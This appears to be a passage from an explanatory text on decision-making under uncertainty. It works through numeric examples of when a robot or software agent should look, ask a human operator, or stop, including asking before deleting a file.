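| An available observation could change the action and costs less than it saves on average | Look |
| A person can see or recognise something that the monitor cannot, and there is time | Ask |
| Nobody can learn more in time, and stopping has the lower expected loss | Stop or slow down |

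The visible pedestrian, who steps out with a probability between 0.054 and 0.066, meets the condition for acting at once. If a violation has a loss of 10 and slowing down has a loss of 1, driving on has an expected loss of at most 0.66, so it is the better choice throughout the range. The van does not meet the condition, because the risk behind it may be 0.3, which would justify slowing down, or 0, which would not.

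The value of asking a person, like that of any other observation, depends on what the person can see. Asking a remote operator who can see behind the van through a street camera is worth up to 0.8 at a violation cost of 20. As with the blocked photograph, an operator who sees only the robot's own picture adds nothing, unless the robot's probabilities are wrong or its model leaves something out. In those cases the robot cannot calculate the value of asking, because its model gives no weight to what it omits. A designer therefore needs a separate rule for calling a person, such as a limit on how unfamiliar the scene may look, and has to accept some unnecessary calls, such as those made because a van is pink.

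Whether to ask also depends on the time available. If a remote operator takes ten seconds to reply and the robot reaches the van in three, the robot has to stop before it can ask, and the risk this poses to the cyclist counts against asking. A software agent that is about to delete a file can usually wait ten seconds with almost no harm, so it should ask even when it has much less doubt. An operator who suspects that a whole fleet shares an error should check the estimate centrally, because one answer then improves the decision at every van.
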